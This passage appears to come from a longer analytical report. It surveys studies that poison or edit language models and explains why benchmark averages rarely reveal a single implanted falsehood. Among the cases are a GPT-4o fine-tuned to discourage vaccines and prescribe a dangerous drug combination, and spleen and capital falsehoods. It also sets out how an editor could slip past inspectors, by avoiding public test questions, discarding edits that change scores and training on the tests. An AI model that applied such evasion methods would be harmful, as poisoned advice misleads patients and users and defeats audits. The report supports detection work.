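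### The poisoned GPT-4o

Training on false text can alter even models whose weights are secret. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, which trains the model on a customer's examples without releasing the weights. Using summaries of 1,200 hospital patients' notes, they had a language model write an ordinary response and a harmful one for each patient on three tasks: whether to recommend the COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe, and which tests to order. They used 1,000 patients for training and the rest for testing. For each task, they trained one model on the harmful responses and another on the ordinary ones.

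The training worked. The clean vaccine model recommended the vaccine to 99.5% of the test patients, and the poisoned one to 20.4%. The poisoned drug model prescribed a dangerous combination, ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, to 60.2% of patients, compared with 0.5% for the clean version. The poisoned test-ordering model recommended an MRI scan for 97.0% of patients, compared with 45.5% for the clean version. These changes affect what a model tends to recommend rather than a single fact, but they are the same kind of change, since the attacker picks a narrow topic and wants everything else to stay normal.

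Yang and colleagues then compared the six models on three public sets of medical questions. MedQA and MedMCQA draw on medical exams, and PubMedQA asks about the findings of research papers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the clean twin, then of the poisoned model, with the difference in brackets.

| Task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 81.93 → 78.87 (−3.06) | 73.58 → 69.88 (−3.70) | 64.30 → 62.30 (−2.00) |
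| Drugs | 80.83 → 80.20 (−0.63) | 73.06 → 71.72 (−1.34) | 67.70 → 61.20 (−6.50) |
| Tests ordered | 80.20 → 81.46 (+1.26) | 72.36 → 72.70 (+0.34) | 61.60 → 64.30 (+2.70) |

Yang and colleagues describe these scores as "of the same level" and conclude that the attacks do not degrade general medical ability. Their standard errors do not support this for the vaccine model. On MedMCQA, it scores 3.70 points below its clean twin, with standard errors of 0.72 for the poisoned model and 0.68 for the twin. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.68² + 0.72²), or about 0.99, so the gap is almost four times its standard error. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 5,000 comparisons, so it is unlikely even among the nine in the table. Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes the uncertainty smaller than this calculation suggests.

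The drug model's fall of 6.50 points on PubMedQA is larger but less convincing. The three clean models, which had no harmful training, scored between 61.60% and 67.70%. The poisoned drug model scored 61.20%, just below the lowest of them, so the gap may owe more to an unusually high score from its clean twin. On MedMCQA, the clean models scored within 1.22 points of each other and the poisoned vaccine model scored 2.48 points below the lowest, so its fall looks real. It is harder to say whether the harmful content caused that fall, because each model was trained only once and another run might have scored differently.

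A buyer offered the vaccine model could measure its score of 69.88% on MedMCQA, but without the clean twin would not know that 73.58% was possible. The buyer could also test ordinary GPT-4o, but any fine-tuning may shift a model's scores, and Yang and colleagues do not show by how much. (Their caption mentions a baseline GPT-4o, but the table has no row for it.) At most, the buyer could reasonably conclude that this version is somewhat worse at medical examinations than some other version, with no sign that the problem involves vaccines. The benchmarks would be even less help with the test-ordering model, which beat its clean twin on all three.

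### Ten examples in a thousand

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller amount of harmful text. The study fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 ordinary instruction-response examples and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were creative writing, such as poems, that contained a word chosen by the attacker, for instance the year 1997, to make the model include that word, or another of the same kind, in its poems and stories. This changes the model's output on one task without giving it a false belief, so the study is evidence about how narrow tampering in general affects benchmark scores.

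In each model's most vulnerable set-up, between 57.1% and 91.5% of its poems contained the planted content. For one of the strongest set-ups, Sun and colleagues ran all 12 poisoned models and their originals on MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to a short description) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The average absolute change over the 36 comparisons was 1.0 point. The largest change was a 3.4-point gain by Qwen-2 14B on ARC-Challenge, and the largest loss was 2.4 points.

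Sun and colleagues attribute the differences to random fluctuation. That may explain most of them, but MMLU scores fell for nine of the 12 models and ARC-Challenge scores rose for nine, so some of the change may be systematic. If it is, the ten poisoned examples may not be the cause, because the poisoned models were also trained on 1,000 ordinary ones. Comparing the poisoned models with models fine-tuned on the ordinary examples alone would have separated the effect of the poison from that of the ordinary training, but the benchmark comparison uses only the original models.

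In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted text in models' original training data. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, alongside unpoisoned models for comparison. In one experiment, they planted conversations that made false comparisons, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. However, their evidence that poisoning can leave general abilities intact comes from a different experiment, in which a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' responses were no more likely to be gibberish than the clean models', as judged by their perplexity under a separate model. This measured fluency in models with no implanted falsehood, so it doesn't show how a planted belief would affect benchmark scores.

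### The same training with true statements

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used matched controls to separate the effect of a falsehood from the effect of training. They mainly used a guessing game to test whether a false fact carries over into decisions, but they also ran MMLU on two pairs of models built from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with 9 billion weights.

In the first pair, one copy trained on text giving Spain's capital as Beijing, and its control trained on the same text with Madrid. In the second, the altered copy trained on text placing the spleen on the right side of the body, with matching changes to the nearby ribs and kidney, and its control trained on text correctly placing it on the left. Tian and Rizoiu closely matched the two spleen texts. Each had 1,800 documents about the spleen, 1,200 shared documents that never mentioned it, and 337,446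 tokens in all. The words "left" and "right" both appeared 1,979 times in each version.

The model trained on the spleen falsehood preferred the wrong answer on all 12 questions about the organ's position, while the control preferred the right answer on all 12. In a companion run of the Spain experiment that also included training on ordinary instructions, the altered model preferred Beijing on all five direct questions.

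Tian and Rizoiu then gave each model 14,042 MMLU questions. The first two rows below come from prompts without worked examples, and the third from prompts with five.

| Pair | Original | Control | Altered | Altered minus original | Altered minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 77.35 | 73.28 | 72.97 | −4.39 | −0.31 |
| Spleen | 77.35 | 69.56 | 69.35 | −8.01 | −0.21 |
| Capital, five examples | 72.07 | 73.24 | 72.08 | +0.01 | −1.16 |

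The altered capital model scored 4.39 points below the original. With only those two models, an inspector might well have blamed the false capital. But the control, which had read nothing false, had also lost 4.07 points. The change from the original is the sum of two parts, the loss that true training causes as well and the extra difference between false and true training:

- capital: −4.387 = −4.074 + (−0.313)
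- spleen: −8.005 = −7.791 + (−0.214)

More than 90% of each loss therefore came with the training, regardless of what the text claimed. This is consistent with forgetting, where training on a narrow body of text weakens abilities that the text does not exercise. The 95% interval for the remaining 0.31 points is −0.855 to +0.235, and the interval for the spleen pair is −0.513 to +0.085. Both include zero, so Tian and Rizoiu found no clear effect of the falsehood itself on this test.

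The capital control answered 768 questions correctly that the altered model got wrong, and the altered model answered 724 correctly that the control got wrong. Their totals differed by only 44, even though one model was right and the other wrong on nearly 1,500 questions.

### Losses in particular subjects

Someone who distrusted the average might check MMLU's 57 subjects individually. The altered capital model was less accurate than the original in 49 of them, and the altered spleen model in 56. Some of the losses were large, and some seem to match the falsehood. Global Facts fell by 12.0 points after the capital training but by only 2.0 after the spleen training. Anatomy fell by 15.6 points after the spleen training and 10.4 after the capital training. College Medicine fell by 9.2 points after the spleen training and 0.6 after the capital training.

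Training on a falsehood about the spleen lowered the model's anatomy score no more than training on true facts about the spleen from the same kind of repetitive text. Of 135 anatomy questions, the original model answered 106 correctly, the control trained on true facts 84, and the altered model 85. A fall in one subject may hint at the topic of the extra training text, but here it did not show whether the text was true. Scores in Abstract Algebra, Elementary Mathematics and College Mathematics, which are unrelated to either topic, also fell by at least 10 points in both altered models.

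The overall score can rise while scores on single subjects fall sharply. Tian and Rizoiu also compared the altered capital model with a copy of Qwen that had received only ordinary instruction training. The altered model scored 0.463 points higher overall but 16.0 points lower on Global Facts and 15.0 points lower on Abstract Algebra. The two models' training differed too much to single out the falsehood as the cause.

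MMLU was unlikely to detect the spleen falsehood directly, because only six of its questions contain the word "spleen" or "splenic" and only two of those ask where the organ is. The altered model answered both correctly, although it had preferred the false location on all 12 targeted questions.

### How far to trust a matched control

The third row of the table shows that the small differences are not settled. With five worked examples in the prompt, the altered capital model scored almost exactly the same as the original, so a buyer comparing the two would have seen no change. But it scored 1.16 points below its control, with an interval from −1.65 to −0.66 that excludes zero. Tian and Rizoiu ran this analysis after seeing the earlier results, so it is less conclusive than a planned test, but it shows that a falsehood's apparent effect on MMLU can depend on how the questions are asked.

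The order of the answer options also affected the scores. The original model chose option D 24.2% of the time, the capital control 40.6% and the altered model 28.8%, so some of the differences in score came from a bias toward one letter. On the subject Moral Scenarios, the altered model scored anywhere from 13.3 points below its control to 8.4 points above it, depending on the order. Across the whole benchmark, the altered model scored 0.479 points above its control when Tian and Rizoiu averaged accuracy over four orders, but 2.450 points below it when they averaged the probabilities of each answer before picking one.

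Each control is also only one training run, and results vary between runs. Tian and Rizoiu trained two more pairs for each falsehood, on the same text but with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. The spleen differences stayed between −0.214 and −0.043 points. The capital differences were −0.313, −0.349 and +10.447. The last is so large because the control in that pair fell to 61.07%, far below every other model, while the altered model scored normally. An inspector with only that pair would have wrongly concluded that the Beijing falsehood improves MMLU scores. The interval of −0.855 to +0.235 does not account for variation between runs, because it reflects only the choice of questions.

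Training on true statements can also do more obvious damage. In a separate experiment, a Llama model trained only on true statements still answered all 12 direct questions about capitals correctly, but it responded to 768 prompts asking for a choice between A and B by repeating one passage from its training text. Without that control, a similar failure in a model trained on false statements could have been mistaken for an effect of the falsehoods.

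### The measurements side by side

The success rates below are not comparable across rows. Some count false answers, some compare the probabilities of two answers, and those for GPT-4o and *PoisonForge* measure how often a habit appears. The table omits the work on poisoned pretraining because that work checked general performance for a different attack.

| Source | Model | What the researchers implanted | How often it took hold | General measure | Change |
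|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One false claim at a time, with ROME | 90% of common claims, 52% of obscure ones | BoolQ, Natural Questions, GSM8K, sentence inference | −1.28, −0.57, −0.04 and −0.04 points from the original |
| Han and colleagues, 2024 | Four models with 6 to 8 billion weights | 1,025 false medical facts | High, by the researchers' account | Perplexity | None reported |
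| Han and colleagues, 2023 preprint | GPT-J | 1,038 false medical facts | 99.7% | Perplexity | 7.82 before and after |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 harmful responses for each of three tasks | Vaccine advice fell from 99.5% to 20.4% | MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA | −6.50 to +2.70 points from the clean twin |
| Sun and colleagues | 12 open models | Ten examples with a planted word; no false fact | 57.1% to 91.5% at best | MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge | −2.4 to +3.4 points from the original; average size 1.0 |
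| Tian and Rizoiu | Qwen3.5 9B | Beijing as the capital of Spain | Five of five questions in a companion run | MMLU | −4.39 points from the original, −0.31 from the control |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Qwen3.5 9B | The spleen on the right side | 12 of 12 questions | MMLU | −8.01 points from the original, −0.21 from the control |

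## Why an average score cannot register one changed fact

Tian and Rizoiu's altered model put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, yet it scored within a quarter of a point of its matched control on MMLU. This is expected because the score is an average, and a single changed fact would almost never be detectable in an average, even if the benchmark asked about that fact and the edit had no other effect on the model.

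### The weight of one answer

Tian and Rizoiu used 14,042 MMLU questions, so one answer that changes from right to wrong lowers the score by 1/14,042, or about 0.007 percentage points. If a score is printed to one decimal place, moving the last digit by one takes about 14 such changes.

The score's own uncertainty is much larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a far larger set that its makers could have written. For a model with accuracy p on n questions:

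standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 test questions, the standard error of the score is √(0.25/14,042), or about 0.42 percentage points, which is 59 times the effect of one changed answer. At 90% accuracy, it is 0.25 points, or 36 times that effect.

The true uncertainty may be greater, because the formula assumes that the questions are independent. One reading test asks several questions about each passage, and its standard error tripled when Miller accounted for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

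A buyer who has only the suspect model's score can't detect a change of 0.007 points, because the buyer doesn't know what the score should have been. An inspector who gives the same questions to the suspect copy and a reference model has a better chance, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. But the benchmark still has to include a question about the altered fact.

### The chance that the benchmark asks about the fact

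Suppose a model knows N facts and a benchmark tests n of them. If someone alters one of the N facts without regard to the benchmark, the chance that the benchmark tests it is n/N. If each of MMLU's 14,042 questions tests a different fact and the model knows 10 million facts, the chance is about 0.14%.

Ten million is a round number for illustration, but researchers have tried to count the facts that models can state. The GPTKB project extracts a model's knowledge into a database. Its software first prompts the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, each given as a subject, a relation and an object. Every named object in the answers, such as MIT, becomes a new subject, and the software repeats the prompt for millions of them. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to GPT-4o-mini, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen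 and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) applied it to GPT-5.1. The researchers checked samples of the statements against web pages, and the last column below counts only the share they confirmed.

| Year | Model | Statements extracted | Share confirmed true | Chance that MMLU tests a given true statement |
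|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 31% | 0.045% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 75.5% | 0.019% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 94.5% | 0.039% |

All three chances are well below 0.14%, so the illustrative figure overstates the benchmark's chances. The real chances may be lower still, because another 61% of statements in the 2024 database were plausible but unconfirmed and, according to the 2026 paper, many facts about obscure subjects are probably missing. However, the first two databases often list one thing under several names, which inflates their counts.

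A model's size also limits how much it can know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that models store two to four bits of factual knowledge per weight. At two bits, GPT-J's six billion weights could hold about 12 billion bits, enough for 120 million facts at a guessed 100 bits each. This is an upper limit, because the weights must also encode grammar and reasoning, and GPT-J surely knows much less than GPT-5.1. Even for a model that knew only one million facts, the chance would be 1.4%.

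The value of n is uncertain too. Some MMLU questions require several facts, while others, such as calculations in the mathematics subjects, require hardly any. If the average question tested three facts, the chance with N at 10 million would still be only 0.42%. The formula also gives every fact the same chance of being tested, although benchmark writers favour well-known ones. It therefore understates the chance for the first moon landing and overstates it for an obscure treaty. Most of what a model knows is closer to the treaty in obscurity. In the GPT-5.1 database, 84% of entities, such as people and places, appear fewer than five times.

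An edited model may also answer a question about the altered fact correctly. PoisonGPT's edit raised the probability of "Yuri Gagarin", but a multiple-choice question might offer only Armstrong, Aldrin, Collins and Glenn, and the edited model could still pick Armstrong. The model with the altered fact about the spleen got both of MMLU's questions about the organ's location right. The chance that one changed fact lowers the score by even one point out of 14,042 is therefore lower than n/N.

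### Questions that anyone can read

The calculation so far assumes that the person making the edit ignores the benchmark, but they have no reason to. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU's test on GitHub, so anyone planning a factual edit can search the file for the subject's name. Someone who wanted to avoid even the six questions that mention the spleen could choose a different organ.

A word search misses questions that depend on a fact without naming it. The editor can find many of these by running the benchmark on the edited model, and can then discard any edit that changes an answer. After that, the chance that the benchmark registers the falsehood is close to zero, whatever N is. If the questions are public, someone whose fine-tuning lowered a model's scores could also raise them again by adding the test questions to the training text.

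Keeping the questions secret would prevent this, but it would only restore the chance to n/N, and it would leave outsiders unable to check the published scores. An editor may not even need to see the questions to avoid them. Hu and colleagues argue that benchmarks suffer from "availability bias", because they can reveal a model's beliefs only on topics that their designers thought to include. For example, they found that GPT-4o-mini contains a good deal of knowledge about hobbies, which existing databases of facts don't cover. MMLU's 57 subjects are mostly academic and professional, so it would probably miss a false claim about the rules of a card game even if the editor made no effort to avoid its questions.

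### Disagreements between two models

Suppose that the benchmark does ask about the altered fact and that the inspector has a reference model. Let b be the number of questions that only the reference model answers correctly, and c the number that only the suspect model answers correctly. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between the scores, which is (c − b)/n. Its standard error is approximately:

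√(b + c)/n

The formula comes from assigning each question a value of +1 if only the suspect model is right, −1 if only the reference model is right, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these values is (b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)². When the two scores are close, the second term is negligible. Dividing the first term by n and taking the square root gives the formula, which is a special case of the paired standard error that Miller recommends for comparing two models on the same questions.

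The formula resembles the one for coin tosses because, if two models are equally good, each question they disagree on is equally likely to favour either one. After 1,500 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the number of tails by about √1,500, or 39.

Tian and Rizoiu's comparison of the model trained on "Beijing" with its control shows how much disagreement to expect. The 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.855 to +0.235 points. Half its width is 0.545 points, or 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.278 points. The standard error, as a proportion, is approximately √(b + c) divided by the 14,042 questions, so √(b + c) is about 39 and b + c is about 1,500, close to the actual count of 1,492.

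If an implanted falsehood had made the altered model get one more question wrong, the difference between the scores would have changed by 0.007 points, about 1/39 of its standard error. No one could have distinguished that answer from the others using the totals.

Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. For an 80% chance of detection, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. In the capital pair, that is a net loss of about 108 answers. The spleen models disagreed on fewer questions (434), so the required net loss is about 58. A falsehood would therefore have to change dozens of tested answers to be reliably detectable in the average.

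These pairs were unusually similar, because each pair started from the same model and trained on nearly the same text. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the per-question difference between two models is about A(1 − A) on many benchmarks, where A is one model's accuracy. At 73% accuracy, this implies about 2,750 disagreements on MMLU and a standard error of 0.37 points. An inspector who has only the two published scores cannot pair the individual answers, so the standard error rises to about 0.53 points.

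An unchanged model can also give different answers from one run to the next. If the software picks each token at random according to its probability, *evalci* (2026) warns, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Scoring MMLU from the probabilities of the four answer letters removes this source of noise, but others remain. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that choose from fixed options, cites work in which restarting the software, changing it or regrouping the questions flipped some answers. Comparing two runs of the same unaltered model first, as the method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does, shows how much disagreement to treat as background.

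### Scores by subject and by question

Scoring each subject separately gives every question more weight. In MMLU's smallest subjects, which have 100 questions, one changed answer moves the score by a full point, but the score is also noisier. If two models disagree on 10.6% of those questions, as the capital pair did, the standard error of the difference will be 3.3 points. One answer is then worth nearly a third of a standard error instead of 1/39, which is still too little to notice. About three of the 57 subjects would also cross the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

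Listing every question on which the suspect model and the reference model differ is more useful than comparing average scores, because gains and losses can't cancel out in a list. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) measured this cancelling in models compressed by storing their weights less precisely. Accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate is (b + c)/n, where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction and n is the number of questions.

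Dutta and colleagues explain why the two kinds of flip nearly balance. A model tends to give a correct answer a clear lead over the next option and an incorrect answer only a narrow lead, so small disturbances change incorrect answers more often. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and compression changes 4% of those answers, it loses 24. If compression also changes 15% of the 400 incorrect answers, or 60, and 40% of those land on the right option, the model gains 24. The score stays the same even though 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. Perplexity has the same weakness, because higher probabilities for some words offset lower ones elsewhere. This is another reason to give little weight to the unchanged perplexity after Han and colleagues' medical edits.

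How much a list of the questions the two copies answer differently helps depends on what else differs between them. If the suspect copy differs from the original only by one rank-one edit, the list will probably be short enough for an inspector to read in full. If the uploader has also compressed the model, the list becomes long. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, one method of reducing weights to four bits flipped 8 to 16% of MMLU answers, or roughly 1,100 to 2,200 questions.

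Fine-tuning has a similar effect. The altered spleen model missed at least 1,423 questions that the original had answered correctly, and the control, which was trained only on true statements, missed the same 1,423. An inspector with the original but no control would have had to read all the questions the altered model newly missed, and neither question about the spleen's location was among them.

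An inspector needs a reference model to compare individual answers, and comparing the two models' file hashes would already show that they differ. Comparing answers can also give a clue to what changed, but only if a benchmark question touches the altered fact.

### Would a larger benchmark help?

If 14,042 questions cover too little of what a model knows, the obvious remedy is to ask more. A larger benchmark is more likely to include the altered fact, but it also gives each answer less weight. The chance that the benchmark tests the fact is n/N, and the loss if it does is at most 1/n. The expected loss is the product of the two:

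(n/N) × (1/n) = 1/N

If each question tests one fact drawn at random from 10 million, one changed fact lowers the expected score by 0.00001 percentage points, regardless of the number of questions.

The noise shrinks as a benchmark grows, but more slowly than one answer's share of the score. The table assumes that the two models always disagree on 10.6% of questions, as in the capital pair, and that the model knows 10 million facts.

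| Questions | Chance of testing the fact | Effect of one answer (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) | Effect as a share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,042 | 0.14% | 0.007 | 0.275 | 1/39 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.001 | 0.103 | 1/103 |
| 1 million | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.033 | 1/326 |
| 10 million | 100% | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 1/1,031 |

The benchmark in the last row asks about everything the model knows, so it is certain to include the altered fact. Its average is still less likely to reveal the change than MMLU's would be if MMLU happened to include that fact. Larger benchmarks are useful for measuring general ability because every question adds evidence about the same thing. When a single fact has changed, only one question gives evidence of it, and every other question adds noise to the average.

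An inspector could instead ask millions of questions and examine the answers one at a time. The cost is no longer prohibitive, since extracting the GPT-5.1 database took 70 days, 47.7 million requests and $6,992. However, the inspector still needs a way to recognise the implanted false answer. An answer key would also flag the model's many ordinary mistakes, so comparing the answers with a reference model's is better.

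Comparing two extracted databases works poorly because extraction gives different results each time. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran the same extraction on GPT-4.1-mini ten times for each of three topics, at temperature zero. For ancient Babylon, only about a third of the named entities matched exactly between runs, and 58% matched allowing for different wording. Obscure entities were the least stable, with exact matches falling to 22% for those missing from Wikidata, a large public database of facts, compared with 51% for the best-known quarter. With some other models, such as DeepSeek-R1, extraction was still producing new and mostly invented statements when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours.

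Asking both models the same fixed list of questions avoids that problem, but someone still has to write a question about the altered fact. If the two models disagreed as often as the capital pair did, the inspector would also have to sort through about 1.06 million disagreements for every ten million questions.

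## When an edit does lower a score

One changed answer is hidden in an average score only if the edit changes nothing else. Some edits damage much more of the model than the chosen fact, and a general benchmark can easily detect that damage.

### Edits that ruin a model

In early 2024, researchers found that a single ROME edit could leave a model unable to write a coherent sentence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* called these "disabling edits". The study edited facts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one after another and tested the models about every ten edits on four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Scores declined slowly, then collapsed somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, when the model also lost most of the facts implanted so far. A single edit caused each collapse. That edit did the same damage when it was made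 first on an untouched model, and it moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as an ordinary edit did.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, measured how common these edits are. They applied each CounterFact edit separately to the original model and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse, compared with 37 to 68 for the unedited models. Of the dataset's 21,919 edits, 85 broke GPT-J, 77 broke GPT-2 XL and 21 broke Llama 2 7B, so even GPT-J collapsed after fewer than one edit in 250. One edit that broke GPT-J stated a true fact, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

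The damage to the worst of these models would have shown up on any benchmark. The most damaged GPT-J fell from 49.5% to 26.2% on HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25%, and from 61.4% to zero on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The usual test of locality was less reliable. One edit to GPT-2 XL got a perfect score on it, yet the model's score on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 70.8% to 54.6%. Another edit failed the locality test but left the PIQA score unchanged.

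### An inconsistency in the code

*Model Editing at Scale* treated disabling edits as a basic limitation of ROME. Two months later, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced them to the published code, which did not match the published formula. The formula uses k, the key averaged over several random openings, throughout. The code used this average in one part of the calculation and k₀, the key from the plain prompt with no opening, in the others:

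W′ = W + (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀)

Multiplying W′ by k₀ still gives exactly v, so the edit appears to work when someone tests it on the plain prompt. The trouble is in what happens to every other key, q, which now receives this share of the change:

(C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀

The mismatch does no harm when k₀ is close to k, but if the two differ greatly, the divisor can be almost zero, and the shares become enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average size of the divisor in GPT-2 XL was 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for those that broke the model. The smaller divisor makes each share 240 times as large, so an unrelated subject that should receive 5% of the change would receive 12 times the full change.

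The same paper explains why only some facts trigger the fault. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of nearly every such fact was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". The first token has nothing before it, and its activations differ greatly from those of later tokens. The plain key, k₀, therefore comes from a first token, while the averaged key, k, comes from a word in mid-sentence. Llama 2 and several newer models put a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed the marker, those models collapsed too. The 21 records that broke Llama 2 with the marker in place all had subjects ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and nobody has explained why they caused a collapse.

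Gupta and colleagues' corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. They made the same 5,000 edits to GPT-J in succession with each version. The table gives the percentages afterwards.

| Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |

With the original code, GPT-J's scores on general language tasks collapsed at the first disabling edit in the sequence. With r-ROME they did not, although Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance still declines at scale. Unedited GPT-J has a neighbourhood score of about 83%, so the score after editing also indicates heavy damage to related facts.

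The correction protects the model but does not always implant the fact. Yang and colleagues found that corrected edits on the records that had broken GPT-J kept perplexity close to normal (at most 51.8, compared with 49.0 before editing) but succeeded only 31% of the time. The edits succeeded every time when a random opening was put in front of the test prompt. A falsehood about a one-word subject may therefore appear only when that word does not come first in the text.

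### Perplexity as an early sign

Running several benchmarks after every edit takes a long time, so *The Butterfly Effect* proposed perplexity as a quick substitute. The researchers produced 23 damaged versions of each of three models, with perplexities from nearly normal to about 50,000, and benchmarked them all. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every test, even when perplexity was measured on only 50 sentences.

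Yang and colleagues recommend this perplexity measure only for detecting drastic changes. It would not reveal a successful edit, since perplexity did not change after Han and colleagues' medical edits. An inspector can still tell, without a reference model, that something is wrong with a model whose perplexity on ordinary English is 25,000. But the person making the edit can run the same 50 sentences first and discard any edit that raises perplexity.

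### Many edits in a row

A long series of edits can lower scores even when no single edit disables the model. Yang and colleagues made 107 successive edits to Llama 2 7B with each of several methods. They did this once with ordinary facts and once with the 107 facts that had each broken at least one of their three models. The MMLU column covers four of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | MMLU subset | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
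|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.25 | 36.9 | 57.1 | 68.1 |
| ROME, ordinary facts | 37.5 | 36.8 | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| MEMIT, ordinary facts | 99.8 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes, ordinary facts | 2,170 | 27.7 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| ROME, facts that had caused collapse | 1.19 × 10¹¹ | 25.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |

The second row matters most to an inspector. Even with the faulty code, someone could implant more than a hundred ordinary falsehoods with ROME and lower the MMLU score by only 0.1 points. MEMIT did much worse in this test, probably because it was designed to make many edits in one calculation. *Model Editing at Scale* found that MEMIT outlasted ROME on GPT-J, where MEMIT, also making one edit at a time, lasted for about 1,400 edits before the sudden collapse. The number of edits a model can take therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

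*Model Editing at Scale* attributes the gradual decline to drift. Each edit moves the altered layer a little further from its original weights while the rest of the model stays the same, until the other layers can no longer use its output.

These results come from methods published in 2022, and newer ones have largely removed the problem. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that the older methods make the numbers in the edited matrix grow disproportionately, which gives its output too much influence on the model's answer. They limited this growth and stopped optimising each fact earlier, which let them make 10,000 successive edits without losing performance on other tasks. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reported stable results on Llama 3 8B with up to 15,000 edits.

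Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, explain why some recent methods keep a model stable through so many edits. These methods rescale each new edit using running averages from all the earlier ones and penalise large changes to the weights. This keeps the changes small and makes those for unrelated facts point in nearly unrelated directions, so they interfere little with one another. With three methods of this kind, Llama 3 8B's scores on five language tests stayed close to their starting level through 30,000 edits, while they collapsed with MEMIT and other older methods. On one question set, the unedited model scored 38.9% on unrelated facts. After 20,000 edits it scored 1.4% with MEMIT, 26.3% with AlphaEdit and 48.2% with the researchers' own StableEdit. The rise with StableEdit may come from practice with the question format, since the edits used questions of the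 same type.

The newest approach leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. Some recent models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, look up short runs of tokens in a table of learned entries as they process text. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes a fact by altering only entries in this table. On CounterFact, its edits succeeded on 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of unseen paraphrases, while the neighbourhood score fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. An altered entry affects the calculation only when its run of tokens appears in the text, so if a benchmark question and its options contain none of the altered runs, the edited model's answer cannot differ from the original's.

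### Heavy training on false text

Training a model on false text can damage it far more visibly than editing does. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026, first posted October 2025) further trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on passages about only 52 facts. The passages restated each fact in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. Depending on the run, 10% to 100% of them stated the fact falsely, for example that Marseille is the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time when 10% of the passages were false, and more than 55% of the time when 90% or more were.

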